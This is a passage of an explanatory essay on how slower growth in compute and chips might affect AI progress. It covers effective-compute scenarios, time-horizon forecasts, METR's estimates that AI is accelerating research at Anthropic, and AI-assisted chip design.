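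In the "independent" rows, algorithmic efficiency keeps growing 3-fold a year regardless of compute. In the "tied" rows, its growth slows in proportion to compute growth. Since 3 = 4^0.79, algorithmic efficiency then grows by a factor of 2.5^0.79 = 2.07 a year in the milder slowdown and 1.5^0.79 = 1.38 in the more severe one.

| Scenario | Physical compute after 5 years | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Equivalent years at the old pace |
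|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 1,024x | 243x | 249,000x | 5 |
| Chips stop improving, independent | 98x | 243x | 23,700x | 4.1 |
| Chips stop improving, tied | 98x | 38x | 3,700x | 3.3 |
| Compute growth collapses, independent | 7.6x | 243x | 1,850x | 3.0 |
| Compute growth collapses, tied | 7.6x | 5x | 38x | 1.5 |

The last column is the most useful, because capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute. When compute growth collapses, effective compute after five years is 135 times lower than without a slowdown if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, and about 6,600 times lower if it does. But developers still make three years' worth of progress in the first case and a year and a half's worth in the second.

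The guide's own estimates are similar to the table's. Its estimate is that two years of progress would take three to five years if compute growth fell to 50% a year (the table implies 3.3), and five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed dramatically (the table implies 6.8).

Better chips matter most when manufacturers can't make many more chips. In the last two rows, chip improvements provide more than half of the growth in compute. Without them, physical compute would grow only 1.2-fold a year. Effective compute would then rise 600-fold in five years if algorithmic progress were independent of growth in physical compute, but only 5-fold if it were tied to that growth.

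### Forecasts of task length

Whitfill and colleagues applied the tied version of the argument to time horizons. Their model has two parts:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute spent on experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. In the second formula, more experiments speed up progress, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. If A grows so fast that additional experiments can't make up for the increasing difficulty, progress slows. In the long run, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

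Compute and time horizons both grew exponentially at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, so in the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of several sizes trained in much the same way. A single power law linking training compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each developer had divided its compute between model size and data. They acknowledge that evidence from two families isn't decisive.

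They then used OpenAI's 2025 forecasts of its spending on compute, which imply slower growth from about 2028. Under these forecasts, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would under the old trend.

The delays are sensitive to the shape of the curve. The largest AI models improved a little less than the power law predicted. If that reflects diminishing returns, the delay in reaching week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the forecasting model makes less difference. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

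Whitfill and colleagues forecast delays from slower spending. They assume that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so a hardware slowdown would make the delays longer. They also assume that AI labour can't make up for scarce compute, which rules out the main way that progress might speed up.

### Time horizons are growing faster than the model expected

METR, the AI-evaluation non-profit that developed the time-horizon measure, reports in its latest update that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on the old trend, a doubling every seven months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the new pace, they would reach 167 hours, a working month, in about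 September 2027, before the spending slowdown in the forecast begins.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, shortening the doubling time of AI time horizons from seven months to 3.6 would require compute to grow about 15-fold a year instead of 4-fold. Compute did not grow nearly that fast, so something else must have sped up progress. An early-2026 analysis, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, pointed to reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that teaches models to reason. Reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute in 2024, so developers could increase it much faster than their total training compute. The analysis predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of that compute. 80,000 Hours writes that it now takes up most of it, but the slowdown had not appeared by November.

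However, METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents do much worse on real tasks inside AI companies, and that their time horizon at 80% reliability at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Naam is right about the level, since the tasks agents complete half the time take people only a few hours, not 27. But in both months, the success rate was 10 or 11 percentage points lower on tasks twice as long, so a gain of 22 or 23 points corresponds to about two doublings of task length in seven months. This rough calculation gives nearly the same pace as METR's, at least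 for success rates below 50%.

### A race against the limits on inputs

The 80,000 Hours guide, updated in October 2026, argues that the inputs to AI progress can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. It says AI chips already use about half of the most advanced manufacturing capacity, so even leaving aside limits on power and money, TSMC can double AI chip production only once more by shifting capacity from other chips.

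Steady AI progress also needs an exponentially growing number of researchers, because each discovery makes the next one harder. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 by March 2025. The guide forecasts that growth in the number of researchers will start slowing in the early 2030s.

It concludes that between about 2028 and 2032, either AI will do enough of the research to keep progress going, or progress will slow. It gives a very rough 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, and a 30% chance that progress starts to slow after 2029 but AI can still automate programming in the early 2030s.

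The argument that present growth can't last is strong, but when it will end is less certain. The guide raises a 20% limit on growth in the number of chips as a possibility, not a firm forecast. It also allows that trillions of dollars in AI revenue might pay for a much faster expansion. On the middle path, progress is slower but could still reach the same point later.

### How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

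The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's unreleased models, training compute and staff surveys. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

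AI could offset a severe hardware slowdown by doubling the pace of algorithmic progress alone, from 3-fold a year to 9-fold. If physical compute grew 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would then grow 13.5-fold, slightly more than the 12-fold in the example without a slowdown.

The estimate is shaky, though. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own productivity gain at about 12 times (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*), but METR considered that very weak evidence. Even if a person writes code 12 times faster,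 they may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments.

Narrower tests show large gains. Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*). This is direct evidence that AI can get more out of existing chips. But a company can't speed up its whole training system 52-fold, because engineers have already optimised much of it. Anthropic's engineers also produced eight times as many lines of code as before, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

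### The reply that AI researchers need chips too

Testing a new algorithm usually means training models with it. Whitfill and colleagues, following an Epoch AI estimate, assume that training runs use only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, which leaves most of the rest for experiments. AI agents that help with research also need chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. A hardware slowdown would therefore limit both the experiments and the number of AI agents available to design them.

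OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. So they value the agents highly, but they seem to value a given share of compute more than the same share of staff.

Some economists think that extra research labour achieves almost nothing unless compute also grows faster. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sensibly concludes that the strong version of this view is wrong if AI labour has already doubled the pace of progress without faster compute growth. Davidson adds that compute could still become a bottleneck later, when AI produces far more ideas than anyone can test, and that algorithms that work only at larger scales could also hold progress back.

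In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if each speed-up helped to produce the next, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Davidson thinks the evidence is still unclear on whether the speed-ups will compound, but expects progress to become two to three times faster once AI automates AI research, even if they don't.

Anthropic's speed-up happened while its compute was still growing quickly, so it doesn't show what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this. Its assessment offers some reassurance about 2027 but doesn't extend to the 2030s.

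### Can AI design better chips?

AI could also help improve hardware, but there is less public evidence for this. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs, test them and build on the best. It found a way to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in a forthcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve also made an important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

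Google has used another system, AlphaChip, to arrange blocks of circuits on several generations of TPU. Its advantage over ordinary design software is disputed. Outside researchers couldn't reproduce the published results, and Google replied that they hadn't trained the system properly.

Even AI that was much better at designing chips would take time to affect the supply of computing power, because a new chip takes years to go from design to large-scale production. It could reduce wasted circuitry and wiring, or design chips around new kinds of model. But a better circuit layout doesn't make SRAM cells smaller or help ASML build lithography machines faster. To do those things, AI would have to improve manufacturing too, where experiments take place in factories and can't run as fast as software.
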